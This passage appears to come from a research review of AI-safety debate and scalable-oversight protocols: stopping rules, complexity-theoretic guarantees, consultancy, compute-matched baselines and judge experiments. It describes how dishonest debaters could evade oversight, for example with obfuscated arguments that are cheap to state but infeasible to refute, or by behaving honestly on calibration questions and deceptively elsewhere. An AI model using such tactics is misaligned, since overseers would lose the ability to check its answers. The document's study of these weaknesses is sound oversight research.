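The simplest alternative is to hold fewer rounds. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate for 14 rounds, with each copy reading the answers of two randomly chosen others. Stopping at round three cut the tokens used per question from 57,380 to 12,360, and average accuracy over five benchmarks was 77.3%, compared with 76.9% after all 14 rounds. They also tried stopping once the majority answer was stable and few copies were still disagreeing or changing their answers. This rule needs no additional model calls,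 but it used 18,600 tokens per question and reached 77.2% accuracy. It could hardly have used fewer tokens than the fixed cutoff, because it waits for two stable transitions in a row and so can't end a debate before round three.

A fixed cutoff can reduce accuracy when a model still benefits from discussion. When Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, stopping at round three lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 96.0% to 91.3%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the short debates were at least as accurate as the long ones on all three benchmarks.

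Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a model to moderate debates between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. After each round, the moderator either continues the debate or ends it and gives an answer. Training rewarded it for stopping as soon as either debater had stated the correct answer, and for getting the final answer right. On GSM8K, this method used 3,522 tokens per question, compared with 10,972 for a debate that ends in a majority vote. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, the reduction was smaller, from 17,786 to 12,802.

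The moderator adds one call per round, which these totals include. They leave out the 11.25 million tokens that Hu and colleagues spent on generating debates to train it. At the GSM8K rate of saving, it takes about 1,500 questions to recover those tokens, and longer if we count the training run as well. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning took 336 tokens and was right 83.4% of the time, against 83.8% for the moderated debate, so even the shortened debate cost ten times as much for a difference of 0.4 points. (On MMLU the difference was larger, 67.2% against 62.6%.)

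Another way to save compute is to skip most debates. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), one model answers the question, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence in each position. A small classifier then checks the response for signs of hesitation, such as hedging and contradictions, to determine whether to start a debate. This makes the first answer somewhat longer, but running the classifier takes very little compute.

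On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Fan and colleagues recorded 1,300 tokens per question when a classifier chose which questions to debate, 4,034 when every question was debated and 653 for a single answer. The classifier started a debate on 13.5% of the questions. It skipped debates that would have corrected a wrong answer on 4.8% of questions and debates that would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 4.9%, so accuracy was almost the same as with a debate on every question (82.0% against 81.9%). On GSM8K, debates changed more right answers to wrong ones (14% when every question was debated), and using the classifier raised accuracy from 76.4% to 84.8%.

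| Rule | What it responds to | Cost of the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test (Morandi) | Agreement, calibrated on known answers | One call per round, plus 40 full debates per subject |
| Fixed cutoff (Wang, Li and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
| Trained moderator (Hu and colleagues) | The arguments of the current round | One call per round, plus training |
| Selective debate (Fan and colleagues) | Hesitation in the first answer | A longer first answer, plus training a small classifier |

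### Stopping an oversight debate

The compute and time spent on rereading, extra calls and waiting carry over to oversight debate, because each call uses the same amount whoever decides at the end. But oversight debate may need a different number of rounds. In the safety debates the judge is the same model as the debaters, and the MMLU and GSM8K debates have no weaker judge. A judge who can't read the story about the captain might learn nothing useful until the third round, when one side quotes the line about the fuel gauge. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller moderators with larger debaters, for instance Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B, but their token counts are for a moderator and debaters of equal size. Fleming's $60 bill and the 5 million calls in Kenton and colleagues' study, both given earlier for oversight debates, are totals, so we can't use them to work out how often a judge had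 already settled on its final answer after one round.

Stopping rules based on agreement don't work when debaters are assigned their sides, because their positions never converge, even once the truth is clear. The rule would have to follow the judge's confidence instead. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study could end a debate themselves, and they roughly followed their own confidence in doing so. A sequential test could use the probabilities such judges state, but it would need calibrating on questions with known answers, and a dishonest debater might behave well on those and badly elsewhere.

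In proposer-critic debate, the critic may agree with the proposer, and ending the debate at that point would save two rounds of speeches. But if both models misread the story in the same way, they will immediately agree on the bribe, and the debate will end before either has questioned that answer. This is especially likely when the proposer and critic are copies of one model. Morandi identifies a related danger, an agent that makes models appear to agree on a wrong answer, but has not tested the method against such an agent.

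Selective debate has a similar weakness. The classifier in *iMAD* is designed to skip debate on answers that are wrong but confident and coherent, because debate seldom corrects them. This is sensible for a user who wants more correct answers per dollar, but if the user suspects that a model may be misleading them, those are the answers that most need challenging.

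## What theory says about how the cost grows with the difficulty of the question

The debates whose inference cost has been estimated so far last a few rounds and concern a story or an exam question. Harder questions may need much longer arguments. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, has several theorems about how much longer. Each theorem limits the work of some participants but not others, so debate may be efficient only for the judge.

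### A judge who checks one step

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer with evidence and the judge only checks it, they can solve problems in the larger class NP. Each further turn by an opponent extends the range of problems they can solve. With polynomially many turns, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, and it sets no limit on their compute.

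The method behind such results is bisection. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a computation with 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰). Alice states the output and the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. If Bob accepts the halfway state, the mistake must be in the second half, and if he rejects it, the mistake is in the first. Alice then states the memory contents at the midpoint of the disputed half, and Bob chooses again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

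*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second method, cross-examination, for computations made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits for a million gates, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs.

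| A million steps or gates | Bisection | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 1 |
| Honest party | Runs the whole computation | Runs the whole computation |
| Dishonest party | Invents 20 midpoints, or picks 20 halves at random | Invents some of a million values, or names one gate at random |
| Judge | Follows 20 exchanges and checks one step | Reads 23 bits |

Doubling the length of the computation adds one round of bisection, or one bit to what the judge reads, but it doubles the honest party's work. An honest Bob can't tell which half contains the mistake unless he knows the correct state at the midpoint, so he has to run the computation himself, whereas a liar can make up states with almost no computation.

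Cross-examination saves the judge's time by making the debaters write and read more. If every gate value took one token, Alice's transcript would cost $20 at the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, and having Bob read it would cost another $4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read much less than this method requires. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read more than about log n bits.

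The honest party's work can also be infeasible. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, Bob picks the half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After about 100 rounds, the judge tests one number. But finding the true total would take around 2⁵⁰ steps (about a quadrillion) with the best algorithm they cite. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results analogies and don't expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE.

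### Limiting the honest debater's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater must work in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may use unlimited compute. The task is a procedure of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. The honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, slightly more than carrying out the task itself. The number of human judgements the debate needs stays constant as T grows.

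Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out studies with clear flaws. Debater A carries out the review and records every decision. When it leaves out a study, it also predicts how likely a human is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. Debater B checks each step and may stop the debate at one of them. If B stops at the decision to leave out a study, human raters examine that study, and A wins if about 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

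This result rests on three assumptions. The task must have a record that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately. Small changes in those judgements must also not change the final result too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K: if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result may shift by at most K points. The number of judgements grows with K². In the worst case, K is as large as T and the protocol saves nothing.

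Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million answers from human raters to settle one disputed step. Researchers seldom try to minimise the constants in such proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The honest side is also only guaranteed to win 60% of the time, and raising that to 95% by majority vote would take roughly 65 repetitions.

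These human judgements are needed only during training. When a user asks a question after training, the two models still debate, but no human takes part, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects. Answering the question therefore takes compute for A's complete record and for B's check of it, and both grow with the length of the task.

### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

Bisection seems to take less compute, because A doesn't have to write everything out. But it works only if the honest debater can locate the mistake, and a dishonest opponent can make that infeasible. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in experiments.

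*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a lie can take very little computation to tell but an infeasible amount to refute. In the example, a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that efficiently.

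If Bob guesses instead, he rarely finds the false step. If one step in a million is false, choosing a half at random in each of 20 rounds leads him to it in about one debate in a million. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because A must write out every step, but the debaters then no longer save computation by examining only a small part of the argument.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next level and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. In the prime example, Bob can assign each interval a small chance of containing a factor. Alice can't find the factor either, so she can't show that his estimate is wrong, and her expected reward stays small.

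An honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that can survive Bob's doubts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she is right. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false claim. An early preprint defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

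The guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, and his strategy may have to be tailored to a particular Alice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists whose work is a bounded multiple of Alice's, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The multiple is also large, because it contains the factor q·2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims per level and more than ten billion for ten. Alice usually needs many subclaims that support one another to make ρ much smaller than q, so making her argument stable usually raises the bound on Bob's work.

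Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove that factor and strengthen the guarantee. Their protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and if this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim that Bob draws at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's claim is false, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim, so over d levels Bob catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ.

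One example is a claim that depends on whether most of 99 published papers support it. The table gives ρ for three cases, assuming that three levels of argument all have the same form.

| How the subclaims decide the claim | False subclaims needed for a lie | ρ | Average runs to catch a lie (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, and Alice says 66 of 99 are true | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority, and Alice says 50 of 99 are true | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
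| All 99 must be true | 1 of the 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, 174 runs are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. If each run cost 26 cents, like the debate in the earlier example, the total would be about $45. In the last case, random sampling takes as many runs as there are subclaims at the bottom level, so it saves nothing over checking them all.

A long chain of reasoning in which every step must be right resembles the last case. In bisection, both halves have to be correct, so ρ is 2 at each level, which multiplies to about a million over 20 levels. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can learn about human judgements only by asking for them needs at least 0.9ρᵈ queries to be right 95% of the time. This count includes the honest debater's own queries, so doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human's share to one query, but the total is still subject to the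 bound.

### Guarantees with a single model

Consultancy has no opponent to point out the flaw, so the judge has to find it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every task that depends on outside judgements. If one wrong answer among a million could change the result, the judge would need to check all of them.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is robust, so that changing a small fraction ε of the judgements never changes the result. If ε is 1%, a false result requires more than 10,000 wrong answers out of a million, and 299 random checks would find at least one with 95% probability. The protocols also make the model commit to its answers before it sees which ones the judge will check, so that it can't change them afterwards. If the model's compute is limited, the number of checks is proportional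 to 1/ε, however long the computation. Guarding against a model with unlimited compute takes more checks when some judgements depend on the answers to earlier ones.

Robustness is closely related to the stability condition in debate. Li and colleagues show that a robust task has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. The model still has to carry out the whole task, but the user runs one model instead of two.

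Human judges also make mistakes while checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, using a protocol they liken to consultancy. The judge requests details from one model and checks them, rejecting the claim if any check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they give the judge more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

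How much this procedure saves depends on what each check can detect. In one of their examples, an organiser must decide whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check misses the conflict 99% of the time. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, whereas checking every requirement takes 100.

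Another example is checking a claimed product of two matrices. Freivalds's classic test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Five such tests leave at most about a 3% chance of accepting a wrong product, before allowing for human error. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person could meet their error targets with five small checks, but not by multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort. They assumed values for how demanding each task is, since they ran no trials with people.

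### What judges read in experiments

In most of these theorems, the judge can ignore nearly all of the argument. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the judge reads every speech, and the debaters don't have to divide their claims into parts that the judge could check separately.

Having the judge read the whole transcript makes almost no difference to the cost of a short debate with a model judge, but it becomes a problem with human judges and long arguments. At nine minutes per 1,200 tokens, roughly the pace of Khan and colleagues' human judges, a person would need about 125 hours to read a million-token transcript. With cross-examination, the judge would need to read only 23 bits.

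The theorems also assume that the judge follows known rules, so that Bob can identify a gate or step that the judge will recognise as wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, leaves open how much a judge must read when it is itself a language model, whose rules the debaters can't inspect, or when the debaters have limited compute. It also leaves open whether debates between language models need only logarithmically many queries. Answering that would take experiments that measure how much the judge reads as the task grows from hundreds of steps to millions, and a debate fixed at three rounds can't provide that measurement.

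## What it means to give a single model the same compute

The three-round debate about the captain uses as much compute as seven direct answers from Claude Opus 5.5. If it leads to better verdicts than one direct answer, the reason may be the arguing or just the extra compute. To tell which, researchers need to compare the debate with a method that uses the same compute without any arguing, and "the same compute" can mean several things.

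### Six resources that cannot all be equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE method tracks reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent samples and tool calls. No alternative to debate can use the same amount of all six resources as a debate does. The table shows how many direct answers from Opus use the same amount of each resource as the 26-cent debate priced earlier, with 500 reasoning tokens per call.

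| Resource held equal | Used by the debate | Direct answers that use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 3,500 | 7 |
| Total tokens | 50,300 | 6.7 |
| Money, paying for the story with every answer | 26.2 cents | 6.9 |
| Money, paying for the story once | 26.2 cents | 23 |
| Delay | 4 calls in a row | Any number, if they run in parallel |

The number of direct answers rises from 7 to 23 because the prompt they share is paid for only once. The debaters' prompts differ from each other and change every round, but if the debaters cache the story between rounds, the debate costs 17 cents, which pays for 14 answers. The 23 answers contain 11,500 reasoning tokens, more than three times as many as the debate, so spending the same money doesn't equalize the reasoning. The number of independent samples can't be matched either, because both debaters argue for assigned answers and so produce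 none.

Tool calls matter because Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations, and they gave consultants the same tool. If a rival method lacked it, any benefit from the checker would be counted as a benefit of debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to name, before they look at any results, the resources they will hold equal, and to report the others as well. The match doesn't have to be exact. If a rival uses no more of the named resources than the debate and does at least as well, it rules out a gain from debating. To show a gain, the debate has to beat a rival that uses at least as much. Beating a rival that uses less doesn't settle whether debating helped, and most comparisons with a single direct answer are of this kind.

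In multi-agent debate, a researcher can check whether the later rounds improved accuracy without making extra model calls. The researcher takes a vote among the first-round answers, which the models gave before reading each other's. If the vote is as accurate as the full debate, the later rounds didn't improve accuracy. This check doesn't work for assigned debates, because the debaters don't choose which answers to defend in their opening speeches. The closest equivalent is to ask the judge for a verdict after the first round.

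In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a system with a proposer and a reviewer solved 14 of 15 hard programming tasks, using 2,643 tokens per task. A single model reasoning at length solved 13 and used 4,137 tokens per task, 1.57 times as many. Because the single model used more tokens, the comparison could in principle show a gain for the two-role system, but the lead is one task in a single run. Even a reliable lead would show a gain only over this way of using a single model, because there might be a better way to use 4,137 tokens.

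### How many samples match a debate

A debate uses more tokens than the same number of independent calls because the participants also read one another's outputs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a multi-agent debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and a single sample takes c prompt tokens and ℓ output tokens.

1. The agents make KT calls, each with a prompt and an output. That takes KT(c + ℓ) tokens.
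2. From the second round on, each agent also reads what its K − 1 peers wrote in the round before. Over T − 1 rounds, this adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.
3. One sample takes c + ℓ tokens, so dividing the total by c + ℓ gives the matching number of samples: KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r. Here r is ℓ/(c + ℓ), the share of a sample's tokens that are output.

With three agents, three rounds and r equal to 0.5, the debate uses as much compute as 9 + 6 = 15 samples from a single model, although the agents make only nine calls. Comparing the debate with a vote among nine samples would give the debate six samples' worth of extra compute.

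The number of samples that matches a debate depends on the debate's rules. If each agent rereads every message from all earlier rounds, the second term becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r, and the number rises from 15 to 22.5. Hidden reasoning lowers the number because it counts as output but peers never read it. If only a tenth of each output is visible, the number falls from 15 to 9.6. Matching money instead lowers it to 11 in the same example, because the extra tokens in a debate are input, which costs a fifth as much as output at current prices.

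For the two-sided debate about the captain, the full-history version of the formula gives 6 + 12r. The story makes up nearly all of each prompt, so r is close to zero, and the debate uses as much compute as a little over six samples from a single model, not counting the judge. This agrees with the earlier rule of thumb that a debate of R rounds uses somewhat more compute than 2R direct answers.

### Rivals for an oversight debate

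Research on multi-agent debate usually compares debate with a vote among independent samples. Oversight debate could be compared with several alternatives, since the money could go to the judge, to the strong model or to some other arrangement of the two. The next table shows what roughly 26 cents buys at the prices used so far.

| Rival | What about 26 cents buys | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
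| The judge answers many times and votes | About 1,000 answers from Haiku, without the story | The judge is right more often than not on its own |
| The strong model votes with itself | 7 to 23 answers from Opus | The model is honest, and its samples make different mistakes |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the judge | Almost as many answers, each checked by Haiku | The judge can recognise a right answer |
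| A second consultant, arguing separately for the other option | Two three-round consultancies | The judge can weigh two cases that never respond to each other |
| Independent critics | One answer and five critiques | A critic can find the flaw in one reading, and the judge can tell a fair objection from an unfair one |
| A stronger judge | One verdict from Opus with about 13,000 reasoning tokens, without the story | Someone trusts the stronger judge |

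Even a thousand answers from a judge that hasn't read the story are of little use, because voting on them amplifies whatever tendency the judge already has. On a two-option question, a judge with a 60% chance of being right on each try would be right 71% of the time after a vote among seven tries, while a judge with a 40% chance would be right only 29% of the time.

Two consultancies are a good control for a debate. If each consultant may write 150 words per speech, they give the judge the same 900 words of argument as a debate and cost 26.0 cents, compared with 26.2 cents for the debate. Apart from the judge's questions, the main difference is that the debaters can answer each other. A single assigned consultant is a weaker baseline, both because it costs less and because nobody objects when it argues for the wrong answer.

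The right choice among these baselines depends on whether the user already has a proposed answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the person overseeing a deployed model is often deciding whether to accept one answer. The natural comparison is then with a judge who rules on that answer without hearing any argument, one of the baselines Elasky and colleagues used. If there is no proposed answer yet, the judge can answer the question unaided, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues.

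Another rival method is to let Haiku, the judge, read the story, which costs about a tenth of a cent. This would defeat the purpose of the experiment, because the hidden story stands in for expertise that a real judge lacks and can't get. Experimenters therefore forbid it, and the same restriction has to apply to every rival method that relies on the judge.

### Is the strong model's vote a fair standard?

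Someone who only wants correct answers would spend the 26 cents sampling answers from the strong model and take the most common one. This vote is the hardest baseline for debate to beat when the strong model can read the story and the judge can't. Debate may still be worth keeping even if it doesn't beat the vote.

The vote can't remove a lie or a mistake that recurs in every sample, so relying on the vote means assuming what oversight is supposed to check. Even honest mistakes recur often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses 10,000 attempts by each of several models at 128 competition mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B solved an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct solution 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With enough attempts, 98% of the problems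 had at least one correct solution, but the most common answer was still right only about 43% of the time.

Asking a different model helps less than it would if the models failed independently. Gemma 7B mostly failed on the same problems as Llama, and the correlation between their success rates was 0.80. Mixing the two raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution by 1.6 points, instead of the 5 points expected from independent failures. Shared failures can also weaken a debate or a panel of critics, since a critic that shares the proposer's blind spot will miss the error.

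Defenders of the vote can reply that a protocol has to bring some benefit that justifies its extra compute. If a judge who has heard a debate is right less often than the model was before the debate, the user has used seven times as much compute to get a worse answer. Pointing out that the model might be dishonest doesn't settle this, because the same argument would excuse any protocol, however poor.

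Whether the vote or the debate is better depends on how sure the user is that the model is honest. Suppose the strong model is right 95% of the time if it is honest and always wrong if it isn't, while a debate makes the judge right 80% of the time in both cases. The vote is then better only if the user is at least 84% sure that the model is honest. This calculation's weak point is assuming that debate works equally well in both cases. A debate between two copies of a dishonest model might go much worse than one between honest copies told to take sides, and an experiment with honest models can't measure how much worse.

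The strong model's vote is therefore a fair standard for the claim that debate gives better answers. To test the claim that debate makes answers easier to check, an experiment should report the judge's accuracy separately for questions the vote gets right and questions it gets wrong. Accuracy on the first set is how often the judge keeps a correct answer, and accuracy on the second is how often it catches an error. Both figures are needed because a protocol could do well on one set by doing badly on the other.

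### Best-of-n with a judge who makes mistakes

Best-of-n uses the extra compute to generate more answers and leaves the decision with the judge. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. Generating more answers makes the judge more likely to accept at least one, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 82%.

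Iyengar derives the exact formula for a selector that picks at random among the accepted answers. If a is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the selector picks a right answer from n answers with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). The table shows the result for this judge and for a stricter one that accepts only 20% of wrong answers.

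| Answers drawn | Judge accepts 30% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Limit | 81.8% | 87.1% |

Three answers with the stricter judge do better than any number of answers with the more lenient judge. With only one answer, using either judge is worse than using no judge, because the answer was right 60% of the time before a judge could reject it.

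This is the best case for spending money on a debate instead of on more samples. If hearing a debate about each proposed answer cuts false acceptance from 30% to 20%, it achieves something that sampling can't. But producing and debating one answer costs about 30 cents, and it takes 1.6 answers on average to get one accepted, so each accepted answer costs about 48 cents, compared with about 6 cents when Haiku judges alone. That is roughly $8 extra for every wrong answer avoided, which is little for a medical decision but a lot for a quiz.

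The example assumes that all questions are equally hard, that the answers to a question are independent, and that the judge makes mistakes at fixed rates, independently for each answer. It also counts a question with no accepted answer as a failure. The ceiling on accuracy drops if the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and 30% on the other half, still averaging 60%. With the laxer judge, accepted answers are right 96% of the time on the easy half but 56% on the hard half, so overall accuracy can't exceed 76%.

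Researchers first ran into such ceilings with computer programs, where the selector is a set of tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed how much repeated sampling depends on those tests, which can pass faulty programs and fail correct ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran a much more thorough set on them. If a weak model's accepted attempts are right less often than a strong model's first attempt, no amount of resampling lets the weak model catch up. They found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

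They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Even with free compute, the best number was often below ten, and sometimes zero. The mixed example above shows why. Suppose a wrong accepted answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good. An accepted answer is still well worth having on the easy half, but on the hard half it does more harm than good on average. The first few attempts settle most of the easy questions, so nearly all later acceptances come from the hard ones.

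*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related effect: the more attempts it takes before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If a test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong when one attempt in ten passes, and about half are wrong when one in fifty passes. When human experts and language models rechecked accepted answers, the models underestimated how many were wrong. A user who relies on a model to audit the selector may therefore think best-of-n is safer than it is.

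Asking the judge several times about the same answer doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The next table compares one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts.

| Majority of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
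|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up by a factor of 1.05 | Down by a factor of 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | Up by a factor of 1.03 | Up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

More verdicts raise the ceiling only if they increase the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On MATH-500 they didn't, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine verdicts on such an answer mostly repeat the same mistake. A debate might help, since it gives the judges something new to read, but these data don't include one.

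The gap between model and judge also matters. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a small and early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the accepted programs of weaker models are more often wrong. A weak model writes many more wrong programs for every right one, so even if the tests let only a small fraction of them through, these can make up a larger share of its accepted programs. Iyengar's result is the more worrying one for oversight because it suggests that a fixed check will let through a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, so a false acceptance rate measured on one model can't be applied to its successor.

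### When talking can add information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if the agents' private evidence reveals nothing about the right answer beyond what the shared material already reveals, then no transcript of their discussion can reveal more, however long it runs. Each message depends only on the evidence, earlier messages and chance, so it can't add information about the answer.

When five copies of a model read the same story, their discussion therefore adds computation but no information. Discussion can still help, since a model with limited compute may miss something on its first reading and notice it when another copy mentions it. But a longer chain of reasoning or a second sample might reveal it too. The proof doesn't establish which of these uses tokens best, so only experiments can show whether discussion beats voting.

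Discussion can add information when the evidence is split among agents. Suppose three agents each see one toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Working out the answer requires all three tosses, and even an agent who knew two of them would have to guess. A vote among agents who don't share what they saw therefore can't do better than guessing.

A judge who can't see the story is in a similar position. The debaters hold the same evidence and have nothing new to tell each other, but almost everything they say about the story is new to the judge. So the result above gives no reason to expect that debate won't help such a judge. It does limit how much debate can help, since even an ideal judge can't learn more about the answer from the transcript than from the story itself. A real judge will learn less, because a speech may be false. Verified quotations help,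 but a debater can still mislead by choosing which lines to quote.

In the tasks where Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters see, debate gives the judge the results of computation by stronger models, but no new information. Debate should therefore be compared with other ways of providing computation, such as letting the judge reason for longer or showing it a single worked solution. We can't learn whether debate beats those from an experiment that hides the story from the judge.

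### Equal reading and equal spending

Khan and colleagues did set the same 900-word limit for debate and consultancy transcripts, so that the judge would get the same amount of argument in both, and because model judges tend to favour longer speeches. A better verdict after a debate therefore can't be explained by the judge having had more to read.

Comparing debate and consultancy at equal reading for the judge leaves the spending unequal. At one draft per speech, 900 words of debate cost 26.2 cents to produce, against 14.4 cents for a consultancy. The comparison shows which transcript is more useful to the judge, but not whether the consultancy would have caught up if it had also been given 26.2 cents.

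When a human judge reads the same amount in a debate and a consultancy, the two can cost nearly the same. Each judgement costs about $5.40, and the arguments bring the total to around $5.66 for the debate and $5.54 for the consultancy, a difference of 2%, provided the judge spends equal time on both. A model judge reads 900 words for about a hundredth of a cent, so the total depends almost entirely on the cost of the arguments, and equal reading does little to make the totals equal.

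### A fair test

1. State whether the aim is better answers or a check on answers from a model the user doesn't trust. Include the strong model's vote in both cases, along with at least one rival that relies on the same judge, such as best-of-n or two separate consultancies.
2. Give every method the same tools, and keep the judge, the judge's instructions and the material the judge may read the same wherever a judge takes part.
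3. Name the resources to be held equal before seeing any results. Log the others as well, including hidden reasoning, cached input and the judge's own calls.
4. To claim a gain, let the rival spend at least as much as the debate. To rule one out, let it spend no more.
5. Report how many words the judge reads under each method, and use a separate comparison if reading is to be equal too.
6. Tune both sides on questions that don't appear in the test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 debate designs, none of which was really better than the baseline. Judging the winner on the questions used to choose it produced a false gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% on fresh questions.
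7. Give the judge's accuracy separately for questions that the strong model's vote gets right and those it gets wrong, with margins of error for both.

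## Experiments in which a judge decides

Several groups of researchers have had a person or a weaker model decide questions with known answers, with and without a debate to help. They mostly wanted to measure accuracy, but they also varied the number of rounds, drafts, questions and judges, so we can compare their results with the inference costs worked out earlier.

### A judge who cannot see the evidence

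Khan and colleagues tested the arrangement in the captain example. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo served as the debaters and the model judge, and the debaters wrote sixteen drafts of each speech. In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Share of right verdicts | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
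| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge who has read the story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The last human figure is an estimate based on the people who originally tested the dataset. The model judge's figures also come from only 47 questions, but debate still outperformed consultancy when Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions.

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge that hasn't seen the story and one that has, which is right 92.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is right just as often when it simply reads the story and answers. For a user who trusts the model, debate therefore takes 386 outputs instead of one and lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. It raises accuracy by 28 points for a user who doesn't trust the model and would otherwise rely on the judge's own guess.

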